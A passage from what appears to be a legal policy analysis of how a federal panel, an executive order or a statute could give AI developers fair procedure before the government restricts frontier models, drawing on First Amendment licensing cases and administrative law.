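The council might not have protected Anthropic, because its members work for the President, who had publicly ordered every federal agency to stop using Claude. But the company would have had a month to respond before any order, and the Pentagon would have had to explain to other agencies why a supplier with a top secret clearance had suddenly become a danger. Those agencies might at least have asked which milder measures the Pentagon had considered.

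An agency that can use either a shared procedure or its own authority will probably act alone whenever it expects other agencies to object. Commerce did much the same in June, when it restricted Fable by letter and skipped interagency review. Departments could bypass a new AI panel in the same way unless they all had to use it before restricting a model under any law.

### Free speech and the need for prompt decisions

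The First Amendment might also require a fair procedure. Courts are suspicious of any system in which people need official permission before they speak, because an official can suppress speech by taking too long to decide. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down Maryland's film censorship law for this reason. A theater had to submit each film to a board, and if the board refused it, the theater could not show the film during a slow appeal.

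Mark and Scher conclude from that case and later ones that when a licensing system restricts speech, its standards must be clear, its decisions must be prompt, applicants must be able to go to court, and the government must justify a refusal.

Whether these requirements apply to AI models is unsettled. Mark and Scher think that weights are probably not protected speech, because they are instructions to a machine and people do not use them to discuss ideas. But text that people produce with a model probably is protected, so a restriction on access could count as a restraint on the users. The government could reply that it is testing what a model can do, such as break into a network, and not what opinions the model expresses. If a court accepted that distinction, the four requirements might not apply. Mark and Scher advise lawmakers to assume strong protection anyway, since losing a lawsuit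 later could destroy the whole system.

In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program, and the government told him he needed an export license. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that the licensing rules violated the First Amendment, partly because they gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline for deciding appeals, and gave applicants no right to judicial review. The ruling does not bind other courts, because the court withdrew its opinion to rehear the case and the government loosened the rules before a final decision. But export licensing still has some of the same defects, including the exemption from ordinary judicial review.

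| Requirement | June order on Fable 5 | Model panel |
|---|---|---|
| Clear standard | None published | A significant added risk of serious harm |
| Prompt decision | No deadline | 14 days for a model on sale, 30 for a new one |
| Government must justify the restriction | No | Yes |
| Access to a court | Severely limited by the export statute | No new right |

The model panel meets three of the requirements, but a developer that loses before the panel can only petition the President. If the First Amendment applies, that is probably not enough.

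Informal requests are harder to challenge. In 2024 the Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing speech for them. OpenAI could in theory have used that ruling to challenge the request to delay GPT-5.6. But a court would want evidence of a threat, and OpenAI had publicly described its cooperation as voluntary.

### What an executive order could create

A President could set up most of the model panel by executive order. ISCAP, which has the same kind of legal basis, shows that agencies will obey such a body even when it rules against them. The order could also bar Commerce, Defense and the other departments from restricting a frontier model without the panel's approval, except during the first 72 hours of an emergency, and it could cover informal requests too.

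Such an order would work because the President can dismiss a department head who disobeys. A developer probably could not enforce it, because it would probably deny outsiders any rights, as Executive Order 14409 does. Publishing the panel's rules as formal regulations would give developers a better argument. In 1974, during Watergate, the Supreme Court held that a regulation protecting a special prosecutor's independence bound the executive branch as long as it remained in force. An administration could repeal the panel's regulations, but it would have to do so openly before ignoring a ruling.

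Some powers would stay with the officials Congress gave them to. Section 4713 requires the head of an agency to decide that a supplier is a risk, so an executive order could not transfer that decision to a panel. The President could tell the Secretary of Defense to consult the panel first, and perhaps to follow its advice, but lawyers disagree about how far a President may direct a decision that a statute assigns to someone else.

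The President is even harder to bind than a department, and could overrule the panel or abolish it. The Supreme Court held in 1992 that the APA does not apply to the President, so the model panel's final appeal to the President might reduce a developer's protection. A court might be able to review the panel's ruling under the APA, but if a presidential decision replaced that ruling, the developer would be left mainly with constitutional claims like the one Ralls made.

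### What only Congress could create

| Feature | Executive order | Statute |
|---|---|---|
| Deadlines, voting rules and burden of proof | Yes | Yes |
| Departments must obey the panel | Until the President changes the order | Until Congress changes the law |
| No detour through export or procurement law | Only as an instruction to departments | Yes, by amending those laws |
| A new right to challenge the panel's ruling in court | No | Yes |
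| Compulsory testing of new models | Only if an existing law allows it | Yes, within the limits of the First Amendment |
| Limits on the President's power to overrule | No | Partly |

The most important rule for a developer is one that stops security agencies from bypassing the panel. Congress could create it by making the panel's approval a legal condition of any restriction on a frontier model, including restrictions under the export or procurement statutes.

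Congress could give an AI panel binding power only if the panel's voting members were Senate-confirmed or a confirmed official could review its decisions. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that patent judges whom the Senate had not confirmed could not make final decisions for the executive branch without such review. Congress also could not take away the President's command of the military, and even Judge Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose its own suppliers.

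The panel would decide the technical facts within two weeks, but a court could have the final word. The D.C. Circuit would check whether the panel had followed the law and had enough evidence, and it would have its own deadline for urgent cases. To review the panel properly, the judges would need the power to see classified evidence and an explicit exception from the export statute's limits on judicial review. They would have test results and written reasons from several departments, a much better record than the four-page memo the Pentagon produced in March.
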